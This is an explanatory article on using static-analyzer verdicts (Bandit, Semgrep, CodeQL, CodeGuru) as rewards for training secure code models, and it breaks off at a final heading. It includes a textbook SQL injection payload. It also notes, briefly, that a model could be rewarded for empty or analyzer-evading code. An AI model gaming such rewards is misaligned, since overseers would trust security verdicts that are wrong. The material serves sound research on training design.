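# Static-analysis verdicts as reward signals for training secure code models

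## Static analyzers, code models and the training signal between them

A static analyzer examines source code without running it and reports suspected defects. Software companies use these tools to catch security mistakes before attackers find them. Code models, the language models that write software, make many of the same mistakes as human programmers. Since 2025, several research groups have used analyzers in training these models. The model writes a program, the analyzer inspects it, and the result becomes a reward or a label that makes similar programs more or less likely. The model learns to write code that the analyzer passes, but how safe that code is depends on what the analyzer can detect and how often it is wrong.

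### A catalogue of weaknesses, and one of them in Python

Researchers and toolmakers refer to types of security mistake by their numbers in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue that the American nonprofit MITRE maintains. Each number refers to a type of mistake rather than a flaw in a particular product. Version 5.0, released on October 28, 2026, has 1,477 entries, of which 956 are weaknesses (MITRE, *News & Events*, 2026). Most of the other entries organize the weaknesses into groups and views.

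The catalogue is a tree, with broad entries above narrow ones. SQL injection is CWE-89. MITRE's *CWE-89* places it below CWE-943, which covers query languages in general, and above CWE-564, which covers SQL injection through Hibernate, a Java library. Two tools can therefore correctly give the same flaw different numbers, and anyone who compares their reports by number has to allow for that.

SQL is the language in which programs query databases. Injection becomes possible when a program builds a query out of text from outside and does nothing about the characters in that text that have a meaning in SQL. The following Python function, written for the web framework Flask, has the flaw:

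```python
@app.route("/user")
def show_user():
    name = request.args["name"]
    cur = db.cursor()
    cur.execute(f"SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '{name}'")
    return jsonify(cur.fetchall())
```

The string after `execute(` is an f-string: Python replaces `{name}` with whatever the visitor typed. For a visitor who types `Ann`, the function works as intended. A visitor who types `' OR 'a'='a` closes the quotation mark early, and the database receives this:

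```sql
SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '' OR 'a'='a'
```

Since `'a'='a'` is true of every row, the database returns the whole table. The repair changes one line:

```python
    cur.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = %s", (name,))
```

The `%s` is a placeholder. (Some database libraries use a question mark instead.) The program passes the query and the value separately, and the library treats the value only as data. Programmers call this a parameterized query. It also fixes an ordinary bug in the f-string version, which fails on names like O'Reilly because the apostrophe ends the string too soon. But GitHub's *SQL query built from user-controlled sources* warns that putting quotation marks around the placeholder, as in `'%s'`, makes the code vulnerable again, since most libraries add their own.

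### Three analyzers on the same function

Bandit, a free tool for Python, parses each file into an abstract syntax tree, an outline of the code in which every string, assignment and function call is a node. It then runs small tests on the nodes. The test for SQL injection, *B608*, searches for strings that resemble SQL and that the program assembles from pieces, whether with an f-string, a plus sign or Python's `.format()`. Bandit reports a match with low confidence, or with medium confidence if the string is inside a call to `execute()` or `executemany()`. It therefore reports `show_user` with medium confidence and does not report the parameterized version, whose query is a single constant string. B608 does not trace where `name` came from, so it treats an f-string that inserts a table name chosen by the programmer the same as one that inserts text from an untrusted user.

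Semgrep rules resemble the code they are meant to match, with gaps for the parts that may vary. In the simplest mode, a rule is only a pattern. For instance, *python.sqlalchemy.security.sqlalchemy-sql-injection* treats every function parameter as untrusted, so it matches any function that formats one of its parameters into certain clauses of a query made with SQLAlchemy, a Python database library.

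A Semgrep rule can also use taint analysis, which traces whether untrusted input reaches a dangerous operation without first being made safe. According to Semgrep's documentation, a taint rule lists sources (where untrusted data enters), sinks (the dangerous operations) and, optionally, sanitizers (operations that make the data safe). Semgrep marks data from a source as tainted, follows it through assignments and function calls, and reports a match if it reaches a sink while still tainted.

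A taint rule's matches depend heavily on its lists of sources and sinks. Semgrep's *python.aws-lambda.security.tainted-sql-string*, for example, covers Python functions on Amazon's Lambda service. As of April 2024, its source was the `event` argument that Lambda passes to such a function, and its sink was a string that the program assembles from parts, that starts with an SQL verb such as SELECT, and that contains an equals sign. The rule would match the query in `show_user` if the query were in a Lambda function and took `name` from `event`. It does not match the query in Flask, because nothing there comes from `event`; a Flask program needs a rule that names Flask's `request` as the source. The rule also misses a search that reads `WHERE name LIKE '{name}'`, which is just as open to injection but has no equals sign. Semgrep's free edition follows taint within one function only, so it misses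 the flaw if `show_user` passes `name` to a helper function that builds and runs the query. The paid version can track taint across functions and files.

CodeQL, which GitHub owns, does the most preparation. It converts the whole codebase into a database that, according to GitHub's *CodeQL documentation*, holds the syntax tree, the control flow (the order in which statements can run) and the data flow (where each value can travel). Analysts then query the database in a special language, QL. The standard query for SQL injection in Python reports a path if a user-controlled value flows into a string and that string flows into a call that executes it. CodeQL recognizes Flask requests as a source of user-controlled values, so it flags `show_user`, provided `db` comes from a database library that CodeQL has a model of.

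CodeQL can miss a vulnerability when it has no model of the library involved. In *Getting started with CodeQL, GitHub's declarative static analyzer for security*, Hurlin (2025) wrote a small Flask program that passed text from a web request straight to `sarge.run`, a function that executes shell commands. CodeQL's standard Python queries for security and quality found only an unused variable, because CodeQL does not inspect the source code of imported libraries and had no model of the little-known `sarge`. After Hurlin wrote a query that named `sarge.run` as a sink, CodeQL displayed the full path from the request to the command. The tutorial also describes a default that limits what CodeQL reports by treating only remote input, such as web requests, as untrusted, and not local files or text typed at a terminal.

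Two analyzers can give different verdicts on the same line. In the GitHub issue *Python SQL Injection not being detected for CWE-089*, a user reported that Bandit flagged an f-string query in a company project and CodeQL did not. A CodeQL maintainer replied that building a string that looks like SQL is not itself a vulnerability, and that CodeQL reports one only if the string includes user input and is executed. The maintainer added that CodeQL had no model of the pandas data tables involved, which was at least one reason it did not flag the query. The code in the thread does not show where the inserted value came from, so either tool could have been wrong.

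Each report that an analyzer makes is a finding. It names a rule and a place in the code, and usually a severity and a weakness type. The SQL injection rules of the three tools attach the following information:

| | Bandit, B608 | Semgrep, tainted-sql-string | CodeQL, py/sql-injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | An SQL-like string assembled from parts | Input from a listed source reaches an SQL-like string | User input reaches a query that the program executes |
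| Severity | Medium | Error | Error, with a security score of 8.8 |
| How sure the tool is | Low, or medium inside `execute()` | Medium | High |
| Weakness type | CWE-89 | CWE-89 | CWE-89 |
| Place | File and line | Location, with a trace from source to sink | Location, with each step of the path |

Training usually needs a cruder signal than this, a single verdict of flagged or clean for each program. Choosing which findings count toward that verdict has side effects. For example, a verdict that ignores Bandit's low-confidence findings flags `show_user` as written above. If the programmer assigns the f-string to a variable on the line before and then executes the variable, the finding's confidence drops to low and the verdict becomes clean, although the vulnerability is still there.

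### Two ways to be wrong

A false positive is a secure program that the analyzer flags, such as the f-string with the programmer's own table name. A false negative is a vulnerable program that it passes as clean, such as Hurlin's Flask program before he added his query. Researchers express the two kinds of error as rates:

- The false positive rate is the number of secure programs that the analyzer flags, divided by the number of all secure programs.
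- The false negative rate is the number of vulnerable programs that it passes, divided by the number of all vulnerable programs. One minus this is the true positive rate, the share of vulnerable programs that it catches.

The share of an analyzer's flags that are mistaken, which is what developers notice when reading its reports, depends on how common vulnerable programs are as well as on the analyzer's detection and false-positive rates. Suppose an analyzer catches 70% of vulnerable programs and flags 20% of secure ones. Among 100 vulnerable and 100 secure programs, it raises 90 flags, of which 70 are right. Among 10 vulnerable and 990 secure programs, it raises 205 flags, of which only 7 are right. Successful training makes vulnerable programs rarer, so a growing share of what the analyzer flags will be secure code.

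### From grading models to training them

Static analyzers were first used with code models to grade their output. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) tested GitHub Copilot, then a new assistant that completed code as programmers typed. They wrote 89 unfinished programs in which a careless completion would introduce a known weakness, and asked Copilot for up to 25 completions of each. About 40% of the resulting 1,689 programs were vulnerable. The largest part of the experiment covered 18 weaknesses from MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous. Of the 1,084 usable programs in that part, 44% contained the weakness being tested (50% of the C programs and 38% of the Python programs). For SQL injection, 33 of 57 programs were vulnerable.

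CodeQL graded 40 of the 54 scenarios in that part. The researchers graded the other 14 by hand because the weakness depended on context or did not fit into a CodeQL query. Those 14 include every scenario for four weaknesses: missing authentication, unrestricted file upload, exposure of sensitive information and poorly protected credentials. A reward built on the same CodeQL setup would have contained no information about those four weaknesses.

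Two other choices made the study's task easier than a trainer's. Pearce and colleagues checked each program only for the weakness its scenario was about, even though many programs had others, and they did not check whether the programs worked. Leaving out the check for working code does limited harm in a measurement, but it is more serious in a reward because a model could be rewarded for an empty program, which has no weaknesses.

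*Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot Generated Code* (2023) replicated part of an earlier Copilot study on newer versions of the tool. The share of Python suggestions that CodeQL flagged as vulnerable fell from 36.54% to 27.25%, according to the review *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (2025).

In 2025, researchers began using static analyzers to train code models as well as to grade them. Two papers describe the first large examples. *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang et al., 2025) presents REAL, which is built around custom detectors, and *PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan et al., 2025) presents a system trained with Amazon's analyzer CodeGuru.

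Static analyzers are attractive as a source of reward because they can check code for security flaws without a test written for each task. Reinforcement learning had already worked well where a simple rule could check the answer. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, learned largely from such rewards, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes as matching a known answer or running the code. Security has no such answer key, and the ordinary tests for a programming task do not help much, since `show_user` passes any test that looks up Ann. To catch the flaw, somebody has to think of the attack and write a test that carries it out, then do the same for the next task. Yao and colleagues make this argument for REAL, saying that tests take a lot of work to write for each problem and cover little, while program analysis applies to any program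 without task-specific work. An analyzer also needs no reference solution, and with its version and rules fixed, it gives the same verdict on the same program every time, which a human reviewer or a second language model may not.

These are all advantages of cost and consistency. If an analyzer gives the wrong verdict on a certain way of writing a query, it does so every time, and a model can learn that error as readily as it would learn a correct verdict.

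### How a verdict changes the model

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. Given a prompt such as "write a Flask function that looks up a user by name", the policy generates a program one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A rollout is a program sampled from the policy during training and scored, and the score is its reward. In the simplest case, the reward is 1 if the analyzer reports the program as clean and 0 if it flags it. Training then adjusts the policy to make high-reward rollouts more probable.

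Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is a long-standing method for training a code model on rewards. It trains a second network alongside the model to predict the reward at each point, then raises the probability of the tokens if the actual reward is higher than predicted and lowers it if the reward is lower. PPO also clips its objective, which limits how much the model gains from changing a token's probability by a large amount in a single update.

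Many groups now use a cheaper variant, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO does away with the second network. It samples a group of *G* rollouts for the same prompt and compares them with one another. Rollout *i*, with reward *r<sub>i</sub>*, gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

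that is, its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the tokens of that rollout more probable and a negative one makes them less probable. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping and normally adds a penalty for drifting far from a reference copy of the model. Every token in a rollout shares the same advantage. The finding may have pointed to line 5, but once it has become a verdict, the update treats the import statements and the f-string alike, and the policy has to work out the difference from many rollouts.

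Some numbers show how the formula behaves with rewards of 0 and 1. Take a group of eight rollouts:

- If four are clean and four flagged, the mean is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation. Clean rollouts get an advantage of +1 and flagged ones −1.
- If seven are clean and one flagged, each clean rollout gets +0.38 and the flagged one gets −2.65.
- If all eight are clean, or all eight flagged, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The policy learns nothing from that prompt, a problem that Liu and colleagues ran into and designed their sampling around.

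The jump from −1 to −2.65 comes from dividing by the standard deviation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this among the biases of GRPO, since the standard deviation is small and the advantages grow when nearly all answers to a prompt get the same reward. Late in successful training, most groups will be nearly all clean. If the one flagged rollout is a false positive, perhaps a secure function with a constant table name in an f-string, its advantage is seven times as large in magnitude as that of any other rollout in the group, and the update makes that secure code less likely.

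Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, that researchers prepare in advance. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and the model generates no new programs during training. An analyzer can label the pairs. For example, of two versions of `show_user`, the parameterized one becomes the preferred answer and the f-string one the rejected answer.

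However, both versions return a user's record without requiring a login. If those records are private, that is also a serious weakness, and none of the three SQL injection rules covers it. If the verdict depends only on those rules, parameterized functions with and without a login check are equally clean. GRPO then gives them the same advantage, and the verdict provides no basis for preferring one over the other in DPO.

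## Choosing an analyzer and mapping which weaknesses it can see

An analyzer's verdicts can teach a code model only about weaknesses the analyzer detects, so the trainer needs to identify those weaknesses before training. Published rule lists are a useful start, but an analyzer with a rule for a weakness may still miss it in the short programs that code models write. The trainer therefore has to test the analyzer on programs with known flaws.

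The procedure has four steps:

1. List the weaknesses and languages that matter for the model. A model that writes Flask applications needs to avoid SQL injection and missing authorization, while buffer overflows matter a great deal in C and very little in Python.
2. Match each weakness to the analyzer's rules. Note the analyzer's version, the set of rules and the lowest severity that counts toward the verdict.
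3. For each weakness, run several vulnerable programs and a fixed version of each. The flaw should appear in different forms, for instance with an f-string, with a plus sign and inside a helper function.
4. Record the results in a table of weaknesses against detections.

The fixed versions show whether a rule detects the flaw itself or something that accompanies it. Liu and colleagues, for example, gave their model the line `subprocess.run("ls -1", shell=True)` as an instance of command injection. The command is a constant, so an attacker can't change it. A rule that flags this line detects a risky way of calling the shell, whether or not untrusted input reaches it. If an analyzer flags both the vulnerable and the fixed program, its verdict doesn't reward the model for writing the fix. If it passes both, the trainer has found a blind spot, meaning a weakness, or a way of writing one, that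 the analyzer doesn't flag.

Suitable test programs can be hard to find. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026) found that existing benchmarks for code generation are mostly in Python, those for vulnerability detection are mostly in C and C++, and the two kinds cover different mixes of weaknesses. The researchers also manually reviewed 1,080 programs generated by GPT-4o, judged 61% of them secure, and compared the results from CodeQL and Semgrep with those labels. Labeling by hand is slow, but it is the only way to find weaknesses that every available tool misses.

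The table also needs a rule for near misses, because an analyzer may report the right line under a broader or narrower CWE number. ALPHA, a benchmark of Python functions by Adnan and Kuhn (2026), scores analyzers and language models with penalties based on the CWE tree, so an overly general answer counts differently from other errors. The CWE number doesn't affect a reward based only on whether code is flagged or clean, but without it in the table, a finding about an unrelated problem could be counted as a detection.

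### What the rule lists show

The 18 weaknesses that Yao and colleagues chose for REAL are a good trial list because they come from an actual training project. GitHub's *CWE coverage for Python* lists no query for three of them: missing authorization (CWE-862), incorrect authorization (CWE-863) and mass assignment (CWE-915), which lets users set object fields that should be off limits to them. Several others have a query that covers only a small part of the weakness. The table below compares six weaknesses, five of them from REAL's list.

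| Weakness | CodeQL for Python | Bandit | Semgrep |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection, CWE-89 | One query | B608 | Rules for SQLAlchemy and Lambda, among others |
| Operating system command injection, CWE-78 | Two queries | B602, among others | Depends on the rules loaded |
| Cross-site scripting, CWE-79 | Four queries | A family of rules, B7xx | Found in Java and Go test programs |
| Cross-site request forgery, CWE-352 | One query, for protection that the program weakens or turns off | No rule | Depends on the rules loaded |
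| Resource use without limits, CWE-770 | One query, for denial of service with Unicode characters | No rule | Depends on the rules loaded |
| Missing authorization, CWE-862 | No query | No rule | Depends on the rules loaded |

Bandit sorts its rules into seven families: miscellaneous tests, misconfigured frameworks, dangerous calls, dangerous imports, cryptography, injection and cross-site scripting. Semgrep runs whatever rules the user loads, so a trainer can map its coverage only for a particular rule set. In a small comparison, Zavadskii ran seven analyzers on vulnerable programs in Java, Go and PHP. Semgrep found cross-site scripting in Java and Go, CodeQL found it only in Java, and four of the other tools did not find it in any language. The comparison marks "not found" and "not run" differently, as any table of analyzer coverage should.

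CodeQL's list of covered CWEs can overstate what a default run detects. According to GitHub's *CodeQL CWE coverage*, a query counts toward its own CWE and every broader entry above it in the tree, so the general entry for injection, CWE-74, has 17 Python queries. Improper authorization, CWE-285, has two, but one concerns a Linux login library and the other file permissions. A trainer who mapped coverage at that level would record authorization as covered, while a web page that shows private records to anyone would pass as clean. The list also includes experimental queries without marking them.

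Coverage also depends on the CodeQL version and the suite (the set of queries that CodeQL runs). Across all languages, GitHub's *CodeQL 2.23.5* (2025) lists 483 security queries covering 166 CWEs in the default suite, and the extended suite adds 35 CWEs. GitHub's *CodeQL 2.26.1* (2026) lists 497 queries covering 170 CWEs in the default suite, and the extended suite adds 32. Upgrading from the earlier version to the later one therefore adds four CWEs for a trainer who uses the default suite, but only one for a trainer who uses the extended suite.

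Unlike rule lists, published results show which rules fire on code that models write. Liu and colleagues ran CodeGuru and CodeQL on programs that four language models had written for CyberSecEval, a set of security tests from Meta. CodeGuru reported 11 of the 25 weaknesses on MITRE's 2024 list of the most dangerous, and CodeQL reported 4. GitHub's current list has Python queries for more than half of those 25, so missing queries cannot explain most of CodeQL's low count. The models may not have produced the other weaknesses, or may have produced them in forms that the queries did not match.

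These counts exaggerate how varied each tool's findings were. CodeGuru reported CWE-77, CWE-78 and CWE-88 exactly 46 times each, and Liu and colleagues' training prompt lists the three as a single rule about command injection. CWE-400 and CWE-664, with 38 reports each, are both numbers for a resource leak. Five of CodeGuru's ten most frequent weaknesses therefore seem to come from two detectors. CodeQL also reported three CWEs nine times each, and GitHub's list assigns all three to one query for hard-coded credentials. A coverage table should have a column for the rule, so that readers don't count the same detector more than once.

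In that comparison, CodeQL most often reported CWE-563 (26 cases), an assignment to a variable that the program never uses. This is a tidiness problem, so a security reward should exclude such queries.

### Why a weakness goes undetected

The simplest cause is that nobody has written a rule. Sometimes this is only a matter of time or demand, and a trainer can write one. For other weaknesses, a general rule is difficult to write because the code does not contain the information needed to decide. Consider a Flask function for an online shop:

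```python
@app.route("/invoice/<int:number>")
@login_required
def show_invoice(number):
    cur = db.cursor()
    cur.execute("SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE number = %s", (number,))
    return jsonify(cur.fetchone())
```

The function uses a parameterized query and requires a login, but any customer can read any other customer's invoice by changing the number in the address. If only the shop's accountants have logins, the same function is correct. An analyzer cannot tell these cases apart because they differ in who the users are and what they are allowed to read. Flaws in business logic are similar. For example, accepting a discount code twice is a mistake only if the shop meant each code to work once.

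Intent also matters for weaknesses that analyzers do have rules for. In one example, Liu and colleagues count it as a miss that CodeQL did not flag a use of SHA-1 that CodeGuru flagged. SHA-1 is an old hash function for which attackers can construct two inputs with the same hash, called a collision. But the prompt had asked for SHA-1 by name, and the program used it to turn two strings into a lookup key. One of CodeQL's queries for weak hashing applies only to sensitive data such as passwords. Whether the program is vulnerable depends on what someone could gain from a collision, which can't be determined from the code.

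In another of their examples, CodeGuru reported that a program opened a file without making sure to close it. The program used the file as a lock to prevent a second copy of itself from running. If another copy already holds the lock, the function does return without closing the file, so the finding is partly right. But if the function obtains the lock, the file has to stay open, because closing it releases the lock. A model that learned to wrap every `open` in a `with` block, which closes the file automatically, would pass the analyzer's check but break the program.

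Short programs create a different problem for taint analysis. A prompt that asks for a function to look up a user may get this answer:

```python
def find_user(cur, name):
    cur.execute(f"SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '{name}'")
    return cur.fetchone()
```

CodeQL's SQL injection query reports nothing for this snippet because `name` is just a parameter, which the query does not recognize as a source. In a complete application, another function would pass in text from a web request, and CodeQL could trace it. Bandit flags the function because its rule does not need a source. CodeQL has a query for shell commands built from the input of a library function, but GitHub's Python list has no counterpart for SQL. To work around this, a trainer can, before running the analyzer, add a small Flask handler that passes request data into the function. The trainer can also write a query that treats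 parameters as untrusted, but that query will also flag functions whose callers pass only constants.

Finally, the analyzer may have no model of a library, as with `sarge` and pandas in the earlier examples. GitHub added SQL injection models for pandas in one release of CodeQL, so an unsafe query run through pandas could pass in one version and be flagged in the next. This is a good reason to keep the same version for a whole training run and to repeat the coverage tests after an upgrade. Each weakness is also worth testing with the libraries the code model uses, since detection with one database library does not guarantee detection with another.

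### How large the gap was in PurpCode

Liu and colleagues compare 943 entries in MITRE's catalogue with 131 documented Python detectors in CodeGuru. The comparison shows that most of the catalogue has no detector. The two numbers do not give a coverage rate, because one detector can carry several CWE numbers, some detectors have none, and many weaknesses in the catalogue do not arise in Python.

The researchers' data collection gives a more concrete picture. They wanted prompts that tempt a model to write vulnerable code, and they built those prompts from vulnerable programs. They gathered candidates from three sources and kept the ones that the analyzer confirmed:

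| Source | Collected | Confirmed | Share | CWEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSV, a database of known flaws in open-source software | 8,005 | 1,934 | 24.2% | 81 |
| Open research datasets | 64,685 | 2,869 | 4.4% | 4 more |
| RULE2CODE | 19,284 | 2,485 | 12.9% | 5 more |
| Total | 91,974 | 7,288 | 7.9% | 90 |

The 7.9% is the share of the 91,974 candidates that CodeGuru confirmed, not its detection rate. A detection rate is the share of vulnerable programs that an analyzer catches, and nobody knows how many of the candidates were vulnerable. The language model DeepSeek-R1 translated about 58,000 of them into Python from other languages, mainly C and C++. Many C vulnerabilities are memory errors that disappear in translation because Python manages memory itself. CodeGuru confirmed only 3% of the translated programs. Without them, the open datasets contribute fewer than 7,000 programs, of which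 CodeGuru confirmed roughly one in six. The overall share therefore depends heavily on how many translations the researchers chose to include.

The 24.2% for OSV is closer to a detection rate, since each of those snippets came from a project just before its developers fixed a vulnerability. But a snippet can omit the vulnerable part of the project. The paper also describes no check that CodeGuru's finding matched the recorded vulnerability, so a file with an SQL injection could have counted as confirmed because of an unrelated resource leak.

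RULE2CODE targets rules that real code rarely triggers. CodeGuru has many rules about Amazon's cloud services, for example, and public datasets contain few violations of them. For each such rule, the researchers gave DeepSeek-R1 the rule's online documentation, with its examples of bad and good code, and asked for complete Python programs that break the rule in a way CodeGuru would detect. They added the programs that CodeGuru flagged to the collection. The method used entries from MITRE's catalogue as well as the documentation of analyzer rules. It added 5 CWEs and triggered 16 CodeGuru detectors that the other sources had not.

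The same method could supply test programs for a coverage table if the trainer also checked the programs it discards. RULE2CODE discarded the 87% of generated programs that CodeGuru did not confirm. In some of these, DeepSeek-R1 must have failed to write the flaw. Others may have been vulnerable programs that CodeGuru missed, which are what a coverage test is meant to find. Reviewing a sample by hand would show which was more common.

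Using the same analyzer to select programs and reward answers also makes its blind spots harder to notice. Liu and colleagues turned the confirmed programs into 69,000 prompts and used CodeGuru again to reward the answers, so a weakness CodeGuru can't detect is likely to be missing from both the prompts and the reward. Their collection still covered 90 CWEs, 3.3 times as many as the next-best dataset they compared, and 65 of the 90 were in none of the others.

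### Combining analyzers

Running more than one tool can fill gaps in coverage. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025) used CodeQL, Bandit and Bearer to avoid depending on a single scanner. Whether coverage improves depends on how the trainer combines the findings. If a finding from any tool is enough to flag a program, the combination covers every weakness that at least one tool covers, but it also includes every tool's false positives.

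*Are AI-Generated Fixes Secure?* (2025) took the opposite approach and used a majority vote among Semgrep, Bandit and CodeQL to suppress false positives. This is reasonable when the tools cover the same weakness. When only one of them has a rule for it, the vote always rejects that tool's findings, so the combination misses the weakness. A trainer can avoid this by using the coverage table to require agreement where two or more tools have passed the tests and accept a single finding where only one has.

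Two tools may also agree because they share a rule. One finding in Liu and colleagues' training prompt, apparently from CodeGuru, links to Bandit's documentation for B602, the rule about shell calls. If the finding is from CodeGuru, agreement between the two tools on such a call is not independent evidence of a weakness.

### Writing a detector for the task

Yao and colleagues wrote their own detectors after finding CodeQL "unexpectedly ineffective" on SecCodePLT+, their version of a benchmark of security-sensitive Python tasks. They give no figures or explanation, but the causes above suggest some reasons. Three of the weaknesses have no CodeQL query, and the solutions average only 128 tokens, which leaves little room for a recognized source. Some of the paper's SQL examples also read values typed at a terminal, which CodeQL does not treat as untrusted by default.

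For SQL injection, REAL's detector looks for a path from user input to a database call. It first rewrites the program in static single assignment form, in which every assignment creates a new variable. Take these three lines:

```python
name = input()
name = "Ann"
cur.execute(f"SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '{name}'")
```

In the rewritten program, the first `name` becomes `name1` and the second becomes `name2`, which the query uses. The detector marks `name1` as untrusted because it holds user input. It then follows the possible orders of execution and checks whether untrusted data reaches `cur.execute` without a safeguard such as a parameterized query. Only `name2`, a constant, reaches the query, so the detector doesn't flag these lines. This analysis is flow-sensitive, meaning it accounts for the order of statements. A cruder analysis that treated `name` as one variable would flag the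 program. If the second line ran only under some condition, either value could reach the query, and REAL's detector would have to report the path.

The detector is also context-insensitive, meaning it does not distinguish between separate calls to the same function. Suppose a program has a helper that puts quotation marks around a string, and calls it once with user input and once with a constant. The detector merges the two calls and treats both results as untrusted. If only the quoted constant goes into a query, the finding is a false positive. A context-sensitive analysis would avoid this but take more computation. Yao and colleagues considered the simpler version sufficient because generated programs are usually short and self-contained, with few helpers.

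Most analyzers for human developers are designed to limit false positives, since people stop reading reports that are often wrong. REAL's detector is designed to over-report. It uses heuristics to decide whether a program has made its input safe, and it treats the input as unsafe when they are inconclusive. Yao and colleagues wanted this to push the model toward code that is easy to reason about. A parameterized query is easy to recognize as safe, whereas a hand-written function that removes dangerous characters may not be. The model can avoid the extra findings by writing the recognizable form, which is often better code anyway. Over-reporting becomes a problem when a task has no recognizable form. For instance, placeholders cannot stand for a table name, so a program that lets the user choose a table has to check the choice against a list. If the heuristics do not recognize that check,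 the model cannot write a correct program that also earns the security reward.

A custom detector can also miss weaknesses. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that theirs relies on approximations and covers only part of the catalogue. They mention path traversal, in which an attacker reaches files outside the intended folder, as an example of what the detectors target, but their list of 18 CWEs does not include it. They explain the detector in detail only for SQL injection and say that the same principles apply to the other types. Those types include missing and incorrect authorization, for which someone would still have to specify which operations need a check. That is feasible in a benchmark, where each task comes with a known weakness, but much harder for an arbitrary prompt.

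### Generating queries from known vulnerabilities

Writing detectors by hand takes expertise, but language models can now do part of the work. *QLCoder* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses an agent to write CodeQL queries for vulnerabilities in the CVE list. A CVE entry records one flaw in one product, whereas a CWE entry describes a type of flaw. QLCoder starts from the description of the flaw and the versions of the project before and after the fix. The agent, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4, proposes a query and can use CodeQL's documentation, example queries and a syntax checker. A validator runs the query on both versions and reports the matches, and the agent then revises the query, for up to ten rounds.

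A query succeeds if it reports at least one path through the code changed by the fix when run on the old version, and no such path when run on the new one. Wang and colleagues tried this on 176 CVEs from 111 Java projects, and the queries succeeded for 94 of them, or 53.4%. The rate was 65% for path traversal, 50% for cross-site scripting and 39% for the less common weaknesses. Each query took about an hour and cost $2.90 on average.

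The QLCoder paper also compares its queries with CodeQL's general queries on 130 of the CVEs. QLCoder's queries detected 80% of the vulnerabilities, and the general queries detected 20%. The average F1 scores, which combine detection with the share of reported paths that are correct, were 0.70 and 0.073. But a path counts as correct only if it passes through the code that the fix changed, so any genuine vulnerability that the general queries found elsewhere in the project was treated as an error. QLCoder's agent had also seen the fix for the flaw that its query was supposed to find. The 20% detection rate is the more useful number for someone training a model, because it shows how often general queries miss known vulnerabilities in real projects, even when a suite covers many weakness types.

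A query that meets the paper's success criterion can still be unsuitable as a reward rule. In one of the paper's examples, a Java project's XML parser let attackers pull in outside data. The query names the project's own request class as the source and follows the parser through the project's own service factory. A new program written by a code model will probably use neither, so the query would pass it even if it were vulnerable. The query also checks for the developers' fix, a particular parser setting, so it could flag a program that prevents the attack in another way. Because the success criterion covers only the code that the fix changed, a query can also meet it while raising false alarms elsewhere in both the vulnerable and fixed versions.

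Some of the queries do work on other projects. Wang and colleagues used one to find two previously unknown bugs in two other repositories. To turn such a query into a reward rule, a trainer could replace the project's own classes with those of widely used libraries and add the other common repairs. Like any other rule, the new one would then need to be tested on vulnerable and fixed programs from projects the agent had not seen while writing it.

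## Measuring wrong verdicts and what they do to a reward

A coverage table shows whether an analyzer can detect a weakness at all. A reward also depends on how often the analyzer's verdicts are right on the programs the policy writes. An analyzer that passed its coverage tests for SQL injection may still miss half the SQL injections in a training run, because the policy writes them in ways the tests did not include.

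### Labeling the policy's own programs

The best sample for measuring wrong verdicts is the policy's own output on the training prompts. A person or an executable test labels each program as vulnerable or not, and the trainer compares these labels with the analyzer's verdicts. The sample has to include programs that the analyzer passed. Reviewing only the flagged ones is quicker but leaves the number of missed vulnerabilities unknown.

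Comparing flag rates without labels is even less informative. Liu and colleagues found that CodeQL flagged between 0.7% and 6.1% of the programs that four models wrote for CyberSecEval, depending on the model, and that CodeGuru flagged a similar share or more. A higher rate could mean more vulnerabilities caught or more false alarms. To find out which, somebody has to read the code, as Liu and colleagues did for the most frequent findings.

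The reliability of the labels depends on the question reviewers answer. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, each task targeted one weakness, and reviewers decided only whether it was present. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) asked two experienced engineers whether programs were secure in general. The two agreed on only 33 of 50 programs, for a kappa of 0.36, and one called 30 programs secure while the other called 17. The narrow question gives better labels, but a program labeled "secure" may still have a different weakness.

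The sample also has to be fairly large. Estimating a true positive rate of about one third to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes roughly 86 vulnerable programs. Doing this separately for all 18 of REAL's weaknesses takes more than 1,500 in total, plus the secure programs needed to estimate the false positive rate. Programs generated from the same prompt tend to repeat the same mistake, so they give less information than an equal number from different prompts.

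Each threshold for severity or confidence gives a different pair of error rates. For example, an analyzer might catch 30% of vulnerable programs and flag 5% of secure ones when only high-confidence findings count, and 60% and 40% when all findings count. The looser setting catches twice as many vulnerable programs but raises eight times as many false alarms. A trainer who picks the better setting on one set of labeled programs should measure its error rates on another, because the first set tends to make the chosen setting look better than it is.

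A severity threshold can also be too coarse, so it is better to decide rule by rule which findings to count. Lunghi and colleagues counted Semgrep findings with severity "error" or "warning". One warning flags web servers that listen on the address 0.0.0.0, which makes them reachable from other machines. Every task in BaxBench, one of their benchmarks, requires the server to listen on that address, so the warning is always a false alarm there. Dropping all warnings would remove it, but would also remove the rules about `eval`, which runs a string as Python code, and `pickle`, which can run code hidden in a data file.

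### CodeQL on CWEval

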